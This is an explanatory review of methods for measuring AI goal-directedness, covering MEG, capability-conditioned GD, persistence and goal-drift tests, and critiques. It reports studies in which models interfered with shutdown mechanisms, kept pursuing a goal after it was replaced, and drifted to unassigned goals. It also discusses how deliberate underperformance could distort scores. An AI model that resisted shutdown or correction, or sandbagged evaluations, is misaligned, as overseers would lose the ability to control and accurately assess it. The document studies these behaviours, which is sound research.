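Q is the collection of policies from the second step, and q is one of them. At decision t, the system has information sₜ and chooses action aₜ from nₜ options. E is the average over the system's own behavior. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

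The second step means MEG can detect a goal even in a system that pursues it badly. If the collection held only the optimal policy, a single wrong move would make the score useless, because its predicted probability would be zero. For longer tasks, MacDermott and colleagues build the collection by varying a "rationality parameter", β. At β = 0 the policy is random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more reliably. Negative values produce policies that avoid the goal. The computer adjusts β until the prediction stops improving, and this search provably cannot get stuck at a second-best value.

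### Longer tasks produce higher scores

If the mouse makes ten independent choices of the same kind, its score rises to 1.93 because the score is a sum over decisions, even though the mouse behaves the same way at each one.

| Goes toward the cheese | Choices | MEG | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% of the time | 1 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Always | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 69% of the time | 10 | 0.74 | 6.93 |
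| 80% of the time | 10 | 1.93 | 6.93 |

A measure of how well a goal predicts behavior can rise with the number of choices, even when accuracy stays the same. A mouse that goes the right way only 69 percent of the time over ten choices scores higher than a perfect mouse that makes one choice. If a law set the threshold at 1.0, the perfect mouse could never reach it in the one-choice task, while a mouse that goes the right way 80 percent of the time would pass at its sixth choice.

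MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. Ten moves toward the cheese are better evidence of a purpose than one move, but the extra moves don't make the mouse want the cheese more. A legislature that wants to regulate strongly goal-directed systems is interested in how strong a system's goal is, rather than how much evidence there is that it has one.

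Raw scores from tasks of different lengths cannot share a cut-off. Dividing each score by its maximum makes them comparable, but only between tasks with a similar mix of decisions. The 80 percent mouse gets 28 percent of the maximum in both tasks because the choices are identical, but real tasks are more mixed. If the mouse also made ten random choices that had no effect on whether it got the cheese, they would add nothing to its score but double the maximum, so its share would fall to 14 percent. The practical solution is to fix one set of tasks and set the cut-off for that set alone.

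### What MacDermott and colleagues proved

MEG has several proved properties that the scales in the previous section lack. The first is that the units of the utility function don't matter. Doubling every utility or adding 100 to each leaves the score unchanged, so two experts can't get different results merely by numbering the same goal differently. Multiplying by −1 also leaves it unchanged, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets the full 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. They also note that anyone who prefers to can make the score negative when a system does worse than random. A regulator would probably want to do this, because otherwise an agent that reliably destroys customer records would get the same score for the goal of protecting them as an agent that reliably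 protects them.

The score ranges from zero, for a policy that acts at random, to a fixed maximum, reached when the system follows the only best policy or the only worst one. If several policies are equally good, following one of them is weaker evidence and scores less. A system also scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* questions this property with the example of a mouse in a grid without cheese.

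An investigator often does not know what a system's goal might be. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown way. The unknown-goal version of MEG computes a score for each utility function in a class and keeps the highest score. The investigator still has to specify which outcomes the goal could concern, such as users' opinions, but not which opinions the system favors. This method is probably the most attractive part of the theory for a regulator, because it does not depend on the provider's account of what the system is for.

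One theorem shows that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, it scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the distant one. An agent that is goal-directed toward next week's outcomes must therefore also be goal-directed toward tomorrow's. So short tests can find evidence of long-range goals, but an examiner can't tell from the score whether the system pursued the intermediate outcome for its own sake.

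### The two CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right corner, with a cliff along the top row between them. Each time the agent moves, there is a 30 percent chance that wind also pushes it up one square. It gets +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. They computed MEG for this reward function and for an unknown goal. For the unknown goal, they used a small neural network to search for the utility function that best explained the agent's movements.

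In the first experiment, the agent took the best action except for a set share of the time, when it acted at random. As that share rose from 10 to 50 percent, the known-goal score fell from 2.4 to 0.20 and the unknown-goal score from 26.1 to 2.9. At 80 percent, both were close to zero. A measure of goal-directedness should fall this way, since an agent that mostly acts at random isn't pursuing a goal.

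In the second experiment, the agent always followed an optimal policy, and MacDermott and colleagues made the task easier by extending the goal to two, three or four squares.

| Goal squares | Known goal | Unknown goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The known-goal score was 43 percent lower with two goal squares and 56 percent lower with three, though it rose slightly at the last step. An agent's good performance is weaker evidence of purpose when many policies do well. The unknown-goal score stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal covering just those squares explained its route better than the official goal did.

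The unknown-goal score in the first row should be at least 37.8, because it is supposed to be the highest over all candidate goals and a flexible network should be able to represent the true one. It came out at 34.3 because the search missed the highest-scoring goal. MacDermott and colleagues state that the method guarantees only a lower bound. A regulator who searched longer than the provider could therefore honestly report a higher score for the same system.

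The two experiments also show how sharply known-goal MEG falls when an agent makes mistakes. An optimal agent scored 37.8 in the one-square task, while an agent that erred 10 percent of the time scored only 2.4, assuming the two runs used the same settings. This is probably because a few wrong steps at the cliff ruin the average result. In tasks like this one, where the agent sees the whole situation, a system affects its known-goal score only through its average utility, so two systems with the same average on the same task get the same score, even if one is a capable agent making half an effort and the other is a weak agent doing its best. With the goal fixed, MEG is in effect a performance score on a different scale, and it mixes capability with goal-directedness in the way that Everitt and colleagues criticized.

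### What the stated limits mean for a legal test

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that computing MEG requires running different policies in the environment and observing the results. Recorded runs can stand in for the system being tested, but the environment has to be available for experiments. A regulator with its own test environment could compute MEG before a system's release, but a court investigating after something has gone wrong usually could not if it had only the logs of an agent's work for a real company.

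The measure may also require too much computation to be practical. CliffWorld has 40 squares, and the experiments ran on a personal laptop. An agent that browses the web and writes code faces far more possible situations, and MacDermott and colleagues say the calculation may well be intractable there. A legal test would then have to use either small artificial tasks, which may reveal little about how the system behaves in real use, or approximations, which would make the score an approximate lower bound.

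The choice of variables causes more trouble for a statute than either of these. If the outcomes include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function always rewards exactly what the system did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would be uninformative to score a language model on the text it produces. If the investigator leaves out the outcome the system is pursuing, the score can be misleadingly low. The level of detail used to describe an outcome can also change the score. A statute or technical standard would have to list the outcomes for each kind of system.

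MacDermott and colleagues conclude that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. A high score could justify a closer look at a system, but a low score could not safely exempt it from legal requirements, since the examiners may have measured the wrong outcomes.

Finally, two almost identical policies can get arbitrarily different scores. Imagine two mice that follow the same rule at every fork in a maze and differ only in their first move. One turns left into the maze and repeatedly chooses the path to cheese. The other turns right into an empty pen, with no choices to make. The first mouse scores much higher because its behavior provides almost all the evidence of a goal. Similarly, a minor update that changed an AI agent's opening move could push its score above or below a legal threshold. Examiners could reduce the problem by starting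 the system from many different situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest changing the environment and checking which goals still predict the behavior, as Kenton and colleagues would, but leave that to future work.

On governance, "Measuring Goal-Directedness" claims only that a measure like MEG could help researchers and companies track how goal-directed language models and other systems are, and that this matters for governance and for evaluations of dangerous capabilities. It proposes no cut-off or legal duty. It acknowledges that someone could use the measure to train more goal-directed systems, but argues that this adds little risk because bad actors can already train systems toward harmful goals directly.

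### Attempts with language models

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a MEG score for a language model. In 2025, Tom Everitt, one of MEG's four developers, worked on a different measure for language models, based on how much of its ability a model uses.

The nearest application is *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, which compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with optimal policies on grids written out as text. The model chose an optimal move 97.3 percent of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 78.7 percent on 15-by-15 grids. Once the model has written out its reasoning, it gives its next move a probability close to 1, even if it would move differently on another run. This would be a problem for MEG too. The researchers therefore ran the model ten times on each grid and counted its moves. MEG can also work from recorded runs, but each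 run takes time and money.

In one version of the task, the grid contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its suboptimal moves went toward it. An investigator who tested only the official goal would treat those moves as random error. With the unknown-goal version of MEG, the investigator could in principle attribute them to an interest in keys. The researchers suspect the model learned this interest from games.

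Other researchers have fitted utility functions to what models say they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, drew on 500 outcomes and repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and modeled the choices as

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ converts the gap between the two utilities into a probability. Larger models fitted this pattern better. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples were circular, with the model preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. This is the same basic idea as MEG, since a goal earns its place by predicting choices, but the choices are answers to a questionnaire.

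Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences affect a model's work. Utilities fitted to seven models predicted 94.4 percent of the choices left out of the fitting. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports and to translate from Chinese, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their piece won a competition. The model had ranked that outcome high in half the cases and low in the other half. A panel of other language models, which did not see the promised outcome, preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, indistinguishable from chance.

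The models could do better work. When Zhou and Ackerman added a plain instruction to perform well, the panel preferred the result 76.8 percent of the time. A regulator would conclude that these utility functions predict the models' decisions very well if it counted questionnaire answers as decisions, but that they predict almost nothing if it looked at the quality of the models' work.

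## The case for measuring effort and persistence

MEG can give a capable agent trying only half-heartedly the same score as a weak agent doing its best. Everitt and colleagues built a measure to tell the two apart. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal.

Lawmakers have reason to care about the difference because a system that holds back could do much more after a change of prompt or training, and its past results would not reveal this. Everitt and colleagues also regard excessive goal-directedness as a precondition for AI systems using unethical or unsafe means toward a long-term goal. They point out that many ethical principles call for limits on how fully a goal is pursued; for example, it is fine to make money, but not by fraud.

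Other researchers measure persistence rather than ability. They test how long a system keeps going after setbacks, or whether it still pursues the goal it started with.

### How GD works

Capability-conditioned goal-directedness (GD) places a model's performance on a scale from random behavior to full use of its ability:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance)

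Each term is an average over many attempts. A score of 1 means the model used all its relevant ability, 0 means it did no better than chance, and a negative score means it did worse than chance. A score above 1 means the examiners misjudged what the model could do. A model can score 1 on a task it does badly, as long as it could not have done better.

Nobody can observe performance at full ability directly. Everitt and colleagues therefore split a task into parts, test the model on each part separately, and simulate what it would achieve if it did every part equally well within the whole task. In their simplest task, a model builds the tallest tower it can from two toy blocks out of a larger set. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading is off by a random amount, typically about a tenth of the block's height. The simulation has six steps:

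1. Give the model a separate task in which it only has to estimate the height of one block. Repeat this and record its errors.
2. Take the blocks from one of the model's tower-building attempts. The examiners know the true heights, for example 9.2, 8.8, 8.5 and 6.1 cm.
3. Add a randomly chosen error from the first step to each height. With errors of −0.6, +0.1, +0.3 and 0, the model would believe that the blocks measure 8.6, 8.9, 8.8 and 6.1 cm.
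4. Stack the two blocks that seem tallest. Here they are the second and third, which make a tower of 17.3 cm, although the best possible tower is 18.0 cm.
5. Stack two blocks at random for comparison.
6. Go back to the second step until there are 10,000 results, then average them. The towers from the fourth step give performance at full ability, and those from the fifth give random performance.

Suppose a model gets eight blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. Random towers average 15.0 cm, and full use of the model's ability would give 18.0 cm. Its real towers average 17.1 cm:

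GD = (17.1 − 15.0) / (18.0 − 15.0) = 2.1 / 3.0 = 0.70

Suppose the model took less care in the separate measuring task, and the ability estimate came out at 17.5 cm. The towers haven't changed, but GD rises to 2.1 / 2.5 = 0.84. A model that underperforms on both the measuring task and the full task, whether through carelessness or on purpose, therefore looks more goal-directed than one that underperforms only on the full task. With a cut-off at 0.80, that half-centimeter difference in the estimate would determine whether the law applied.

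GD is even more sensitive to errors in the ability estimate when tasks are small. With three blocks, even perfect choices average only 16.25 cm, 1.25 cm better than chance. If a model's towers average 16.0 cm, lowering the ability estimate from 16.2 to 16.1 cm raises GD from 0.83 to 0.91.

A high GD doesn't imply a powerful system either. A model that can build a tower only 16.0 cm tall, and does so, scores 1, while the model in the first example builds taller towers but scores 0.70. A threshold based on GD alone would catch the weaker system first. A regulator worried about powerful systems that pursue goals hard would also need a capability score. GD's advantage is that it keeps the two quantities separate, so the regulator could set a cut-off for each.

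### What eight models did with the blocks

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each model attempted every task from 30 random starting points, with three, four and five blocks. There were four composite tasks:

- Information gathering: measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower.
- Cognitive effort: divide blocks of known height into two towers, as equal as possible, and state the answer.
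- Plan and execute: find such a division and build it, while each action has a 20 percent chance of going wrong and Wikipedia excerpts interrupt at the same rate.
- Combined: do the same, but measure the blocks first.

Most models fell short of full effort, especially when they had to gather information. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, but did not take them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full effort, with shortfalls small enough to be noise.

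The plan-and-execute task shows how goal-directedness differs from performance. No model did the task perfectly, but two models still scored very high on goal-directedness because they built as accurately during the task as they did in a separate building test. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they were nearly perfect in the separate test but no better than the others in the full task.

Language models often do worse as a conversation gets longer, which could have produced the same gap. To check, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the parts one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so length was not the main cause, although it seemed to hurt Gemini 1.5 Flash in some settings.

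The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks. A regulator would want this result, because a score from one set of tasks has little legal use unless it predicts behavior on others. But all four tasks use the same blocks, and three of them involve the same two-tower problem. Agreement between unrelated tasks would be much stronger evidence.

Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it performed well below its estimated ability. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) tested five models on a wider range of tasks and found that discouraging prompts consistently reduced effort and quality, as rated by a language model, while encouraging prompts had mixed effects. One discouraging prompt told the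 models there was "no point in trying hard", so some of the drop may simply be obedience.

Nahum and colleagues also asked the models to rate their own motivation. The ratings for interest, challenge and value formed a "want" factor, and those for mastery and fear formed an "able" factor. The two factors correlated at 0.66, so these self-ratings do not cleanly separate willingness from ability, which is a reason to prefer a behavioral method such as GD.

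All eight models in the GD study are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the measurement on newer ones. Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before acting, but excluded them because these models often made up the environment's replies. Most leading models now reason this way, so the 2025 scores give little idea of how they would perform.

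The closest newer work, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, includes a check on whether its model's results change when the grid is rotated or mirrored, or when the start and the goal are swapped. These changes made no statistically significant difference. The paper doesn't score the model against its own ability, but the check is useful, and a regulator could require any test of goal-directedness to pass one like it.

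### What GD assumes

The goal-directedness measure works only if the model understands how the parts of a task fit together. Otherwise, a poor result may reflect bad planning instead of low effort. In the logs, the models nearly always appeared to have the right idea, but in three of the four tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

The method also assumes that small tasks demand less goal-directedness than large ones, so that a model shows its full ability on them. This is plausible, since someone who would measure a single shelf carefully may get impatient when fitting a whole kitchen. But Everitt and colleagues admit that a larger task might motivate a model more, or give it more time to notice its mistakes.

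Many real jobs, such as negotiating a contract, can't easily be divided into parts that an examiner can test separately. To apply scores from divisible tasks to these jobs, Everitt and colleagues have to assume that goal-directedness is a stable property of the model. Even a divisible task may divide in several ways, and each division could reveal a different shortfall. Several models showed full effort on the cognitive-effort task but not on others, so a GD of 1 on one task doesn't show that a model is fully goal-directed in general.

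Finally, GD covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may also train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing that goal quite strongly. A regulator worried about goals that nobody assigned could not use GD to detect them, whereas the unknown-goal version of MEG is designed to look for them.

Everitt and colleagues say that researchers would ideally measure goal-directedness on hundreds of tasks across tens of domains, to establish that it is robust and predicts behavior. Their study has four main tasks in one domain.

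### Joysticks, anagrams and falling towers

A persistence test records whether and how long a system keeps pursuing a task through setbacks or falling returns. Such tests were first used on animals and people. In a progressive-ratio test, each reward takes more effort than the last, and the score is the point where the subject quits. *Improving preclinical to clinical translation of cognitive function for aging-related disorders*, which used the method with marmosets, credits it to Hodos. In *Electrophysiological biomarkers of behavioral dimensions from cross-species paradigms*, people turned an arcade joystick 5 times for 50 points, then 15, 35, 70 and 120 times for the same reward, and could quit at any time.

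Other tests measure how long people work on a problem with no solution. In *Decomposing Self-Control*, participants worked through a series of anagrams that included an unsolvable one, and on average gave up after nearly six minutes. But 72 of the 116 had got stuck on an earlier, solvable anagram, and the researchers timed them on that one instead. The results therefore depended partly on skill, which is the problem GD is meant to remove.

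It is also unclear whether these tests measure a single trait. In *Evidence for a Behaviourally Measurable Perseverance Trait in Humans*, Määttänen, Makkonen and colleagues (2021) gave 54 people six unpleasant tasks, such as holding a hand in ice water, trying to solve impossible puzzles and watching a video in which nothing happened. Two factors accounted for 37.3 percent of the variation in how long people lasted. For every task except the impossible anagrams, a person's times on the other tasks predicted how long they lasted better than how tired they were likely to be. They also tried a task in which people moved chess pieces while wearing boxing gloves, but dropped it because people became keener as they improved.

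The impossible-anagram task is the one most like giving an AI agent a job it can't finish. According to *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks*, nobody had previously validated the paper's anagram test as a measure of persistence. A legislature therefore couldn't simply borrow an established human test.

Everitt and colleagues adapted both kinds of test for language models. In the falling tower task, a model stacks 15 blocks, the tower collapses at a preset height, and the model can rebuild it or give up. To test persistence under falling returns, they counted how many times a model measured a block before submitting an estimate. A single reading of an 8 cm block is typically off by 0.8 cm, an average of 4 readings by 0.4 cm, and an average of 16 by 0.2 cm, so each extra reading helps less. On both tests, the eight models ranked much as they had on GD. The exceptions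 were the three Gemini models in the falling tower task, a large share of the eight, and Gemini 1.5 Flash in the measuring task.

*Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test that uses more realistic work. Agents were asked to find 10 to 100 valid items in the code of three open-source projects. Each item was fairly easy to find, so that failures would reflect a lack of persistence more than a lack of skill. An automatic checker counted the distinct valid items, which let the researchers distinguish agents that stopped early from agents that kept submitting the same items.

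Each model ran with three versions of the scaffold. The first was standard, the second prevented the agent from stopping early, and the third also recorded what the agent had already searched and submitted. The table shows how many of the 36 tasks each model completed with the researchers' own basic agent.

| Model | Standard | No early stopping | Progress tracking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.8% | 8.3% | 72.2% |
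| GPT-4.1 | 30.6% | 33.3% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.6% | 47.2% | 69.4% |

The scaffold mattered more than the model. With progress tracking, the smallest model did as well as the others. In the standard version, 88 percent of GPT-4.1 mini's submissions were duplicates, so it had kept working without making progress rather than giving up.

Cai and colleagues also tested two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.4. Both solved many of the 50-item tasks but only three of the nine 100-item tasks, and adding a checklist to the prompt didn't help. A legal test of persistence would have to specify a scaffold or evaluate each product as sold, because a score for the model alone would leave out the scaffold, which made the most difference here.

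### Persistent or stuck?

Language models can get stuck repeating the same output, and Everitt and colleagues warn that their measuring test can't distinguish habit from deliberate effort. They compared the models by the median number of measurements because loops in the weaker models distorted the average, which showed a much weaker trend than the median did.

Formal definitions of a loop differ. *DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop as an agent repeating a tool call with identical arguments and getting the same observation. *TIDE* (2026) instead counts a loop when the agent's actions return its environment to an earlier state or leave it unchanged, and computes the share of all actions in such loops.

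A model might measure one block 200 times and get a slightly different reading each time. Because the readings differ, this is not a loop under *DeLoop*'s definition, even if the model is stuck. Under *TIDE*'s definition, taken literally, every measurement is a loop, including the first few useful ones, because measuring doesn't move any blocks. In court, two experts could each apply a published definition correctly and still disagree about whether the model is persistent or broken.

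*Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) found that agents whose trials more often contained action loops tended to succeed less often, with a correlation of −0.69. Difficult conditions could cause both the loops and the failures, but an examiner who sees many loops has good reason to distrust a high persistence count.

The scaffold can also determine when an agent stops. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes the limits on turns, time, retries and spending that developers use to prevent endless loops. If a scaffold allows 25 attempts, an agent that would have tried 500 times gets the same count as one that would have stopped at 25. The grid study cut its model off at one and a half times the length of the shortest route to filter out runs in which it was stuck moving back and forth, but such a tight limit also hides how long the model would have kept trying.

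Quitting is also ambiguous, because giving up on an unsolvable task may be sensible, as *The Use of Behavioral Reconsolidation Interference in Depressive Disorders* points out. The study used only solvable anagrams but usually allowed too little time. On some trials it removed the time limit without warning, to see whether people still tried after repeated failure. An AI test could similarly let the obvious approach fail several times and then make a different one work. A persistent agent might find the new approach, while a looping agent would keep repeating the old one.

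Persistence can even get in the way of a goal. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) includes a game in which players try to fill nets and can abandon one for a better option. When GPT-5 switched, it chose the best option as efficiently as people did. But it was more reluctant than people to switch, so it filled fewer nets on average. The same reluctance would help it do well on a test of how long a system sticks with a task.

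### Goal drift

A system can also keep working hard but change what it is working toward. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave agents a simulated stock portfolio to manage and a single goal, such as maximizing profit. The agents then received news stories and emails promoting a competing goal, cutting carbon emissions, but were never instructed to switch. The server-building agent in Gervais and Nay's experiment was not exposed to a competing goal.

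No stock served both goals, so an agent's purchases showed which goal it was following. If an agent put 80 percent of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60 percent under pressure, its drift score was 0.2.

The prompt's wording strongly affected drift. When the prompt only stated the profit goal, the four models' drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling the agent that profit was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore emissions nearly eliminated the drift. With the weaker wording, the more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. A regulator who tested only that wording would have judged the more capable models to be the least steady.

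Arike and colleagues also had agents pursue the rival goal as a temporary step and then return to the original one. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially. Agents failed to sell their old stocks more often than they bought new ones of the wrong kind.

The likely cause was imitation. When the researchers replaced an agent's earlier messages with random strings, the agent drifted more as the number of these examples grew. Making the conversation longer had little effect. The researchers call this evidence suggestive. If they are right, a drifting agent may be copying what it did before, and a court shouldn't assume it has adopted a new purpose.

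Arike and colleagues advised against using their test to compare future models, because the best model they tested already showed almost no drift. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, confirmed that concern. Under the original pressure, the newer models they tested showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. But when the same models took over a portfolio from an older model, GPT-4o mini, that had already drifted, many continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the trading experiments. Real agents also take over unfinished work from one another, so a system could pass a test that always begins with a clean record and still fail in ordinary use.

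Some of this drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini followed its goal consistently only when the prompt stated that the available budget included stocks it already held. In other runs, models identified the right goal and bought the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, although it could also be a failure of ability. They ran most settings only ten times, so small differences between models mean little.

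In another experiment, Menon and colleagues replaced the goal in the system prompt with its opposite partway through. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. This is complete drift from the new instructions but perfect persistence with the original ones. A statute would have to specify whether a system should keep its first goal or adopt a new one from the person entitled to change it. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift may also resist correction, so a low drift score isn't necessarily reassuring.

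### Shutdown tests and the wording of instructions

Shutdown-resistance tests create a conflict between finishing a task and allowing someone to turn the system off. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task.

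The models' resistance to shutdown depended on how clearly and strongly the instruction told them to allow it. They were less likely to obey the instruction in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing instructions, than in the user's message. In one version of the test, resistance disappeared in some models once the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority over the task. This suggests that the models misjudged which of two conflicting instructions took priority, a more ordinary explanation than a drive for self-preservation.

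Unclear instructions can't fully explain the interference, since Schlatter and colleagues found that some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97 percent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. A system that interferes with shutdown to finish a job is still behaving in a goal-directed way, even if it has no interest in its own survival. A legal test would have to specify the wording and position of the instruction, and probably require results for several versions, because the same model can follow the instruction in one version but not in another.

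## The case that behavior alone cannot show how goal-directed a system is

An examiner has to choose which goal to test, how to describe it and which outcomes to record before scoring a system. Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that the score always depends on these choices. In their view, the score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property the system has on its own. If they are right, two examiners can give the same system different scores without either making a mistake, and further testing won't show which score is correct.

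*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about agency in general. An observer must first decide where the system ends, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behavior count as adapting. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves as if it wanted 20 degrees, and MEG would give it the maximum score for that goal. The choice of boundary matters a lot for language-model agents, since Cai and colleagues found that the scaffold affected persistence more than the model did. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective. It proposes looking instead at how a system processes information, which requires examining its components.

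### Missing cheese, finer goals and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard develop their argument with the mouse that MacDermott and colleagues used to explain MEG. They first remove the cheese, which makes every route equally good, so a mouse that searches as hard as it can looks the same as one that wanders about. They then replace the mouse with a stone, which can't move, and finally replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

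MacDermott and colleagues can answer the first two cases because their measure gives a system zero for any goal it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so the searching mouse and the wandering mouse score the same. The black hole case is harder to answer because the score depends on how the examiner describes the outcome. Every mouse scores zero if the outcome is only whether it falls in, but a mouse that always goes left gets the full 0.69 if the outcome includes which side it falls in from.

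Rajcic and Søgaard regard these as technical problems that researchers could easily fix. They suggest that GD could help, since it compares what a system achieved with what it could have achieved. This works when a goal is difficult but possible. A clumsy mouse scores 1 if it gets the cheese as often as it can. When the goal is impossible, a system using its full ability does no better than one acting at random, so the formula divides zero by zero. Examiners would have to leave such tasks out, which is easy if they know the tasks are impossible.

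Deciding how finely to describe a goal is a more serious problem. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any piece, now or later, and it might accept cream cheese. Formally, a goal is a set of conditions, and adding a condition gives a narrower goal that the same behavior may also satisfy. Someone who wins a tennis match in under an hour may have wanted just to win, or to win within the hour. An examiner can separate two such goals with a new test, such as offering a different cheese, but only if someone has thought of both. Rajcic and Søgaard think exact definitions are impractical and may not carry over from toy examples to real settings.

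The last example adds a second mouse. Both mice can smell the cheese, and each can see what the other does. The models behind MEG represent one agent in an environment without goals of its own. With two mice, each decision depends on the other, so the causal diagram contains a loop and the standard calculation no longer works. If the mice are competing, one that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell. Game theory offers ways to do the calculation, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and the examiner must first assume either that the mice are cooperating or that they are competing.

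The negotiating agents in Gervais and Nay's experiment raise the same difficulty. A high opening demand is a poor way to reach agreement but may be a good way to raise the price, depending on what the agent expects from the other side. An examiner could make the calculation manageable by pairing every system with the same scripted counterpart, but the test would show only how each system behaves against that script.

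Rajcic and Søgaard accept goal-directedness scores as practical tools if users state the assumptions behind them and apply them only in suitable settings. They would prefer to watch agents interact in realistic simulations and record features such as persistence without first specifying a goal. They concede that the simulations would have to anticipate how people will use agents.

### Predicting an agent in a new environment

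*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the examiner a much easier problem and still finds that behavior often leaves the answer open. It assumes that the system acts as if guided by a world model, an internal account of what causes what. It also assumes that this model correctly predicts the effects of each action in the environment where the examiner observed the system, and that the system always chooses the action with the best expected result. The examiner has unlimited data and knows what counts as a good result. Everitt helped develop both MEG and GD, so this criticism comes from within the field.

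The example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Patients belong to five equally common types that nobody can observe, and each patient's blood pressure is at level A or level B. The table shows which treatment works for each type, first in ordinary use and then when a second drug holds everyone's blood pressure at level A. The AI might have either of two world models.

| Patient type | Usual level | Ordinary use | Level A for all, model 1 | Level A for all, model 2 |
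| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | Second | Second | Second |
| 2 | B | Second | Neither | First |
| 3 | B | First | Second | First |
| 4 | A | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | B | Neither | Second | First |
| Success of first treatment | | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Success of second treatment | | 60% | 80% | 40% |

In ordinary use, the AI prescribes the second treatment. When the second drug holds blood pressure at level A, an AI with model 1 keeps prescribing the second treatment, while an AI with model 2 switches to the first. Nobody can tell from the records which model the AI has, because both fit them perfectly. Types 1 and 4 were already at level A, but types 2, 3 and 5 were not, so the records contain nothing about how the AI expects those three types to respond at that level.

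When the AI knows nothing else about the patient, the result reduces to a short formula:

worst-case lead = L − (1 − s)

L is one treatment's lead over the other in the records of patients at level A, as a share of all patients, and s is the share of patients who were already at that level. The worst-case lead is L − (1 − s). Here the second treatment leads by 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 and s is 0.4, so its worst-case lead is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. The examiner can rule out the first treatment only if the worst-case lead is above zero. If 90 percent of patients had been at level A and L were the same, the worst-case lead would be 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, and the examiner could be sure that the AI would not switch.

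Bellot and colleagues prove that if the examiner knows which part of the environment will change but not how, the records can't rule out any action. Watching the system in several environments narrows the possibilities, especially if experimenters deliberately changed some of the conditions. Uncertainty about the goal widens them again. Suppose the AI pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the official marker at least 90 percent of the time when the marker shows a good result. The guaranteed limit on the second treatment's lead then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the examiner knows nothing about how the AI's idea of health relates to the marker, as may be the case for a regulator looking for hidden goals, past behavior provides no information about the next choice.

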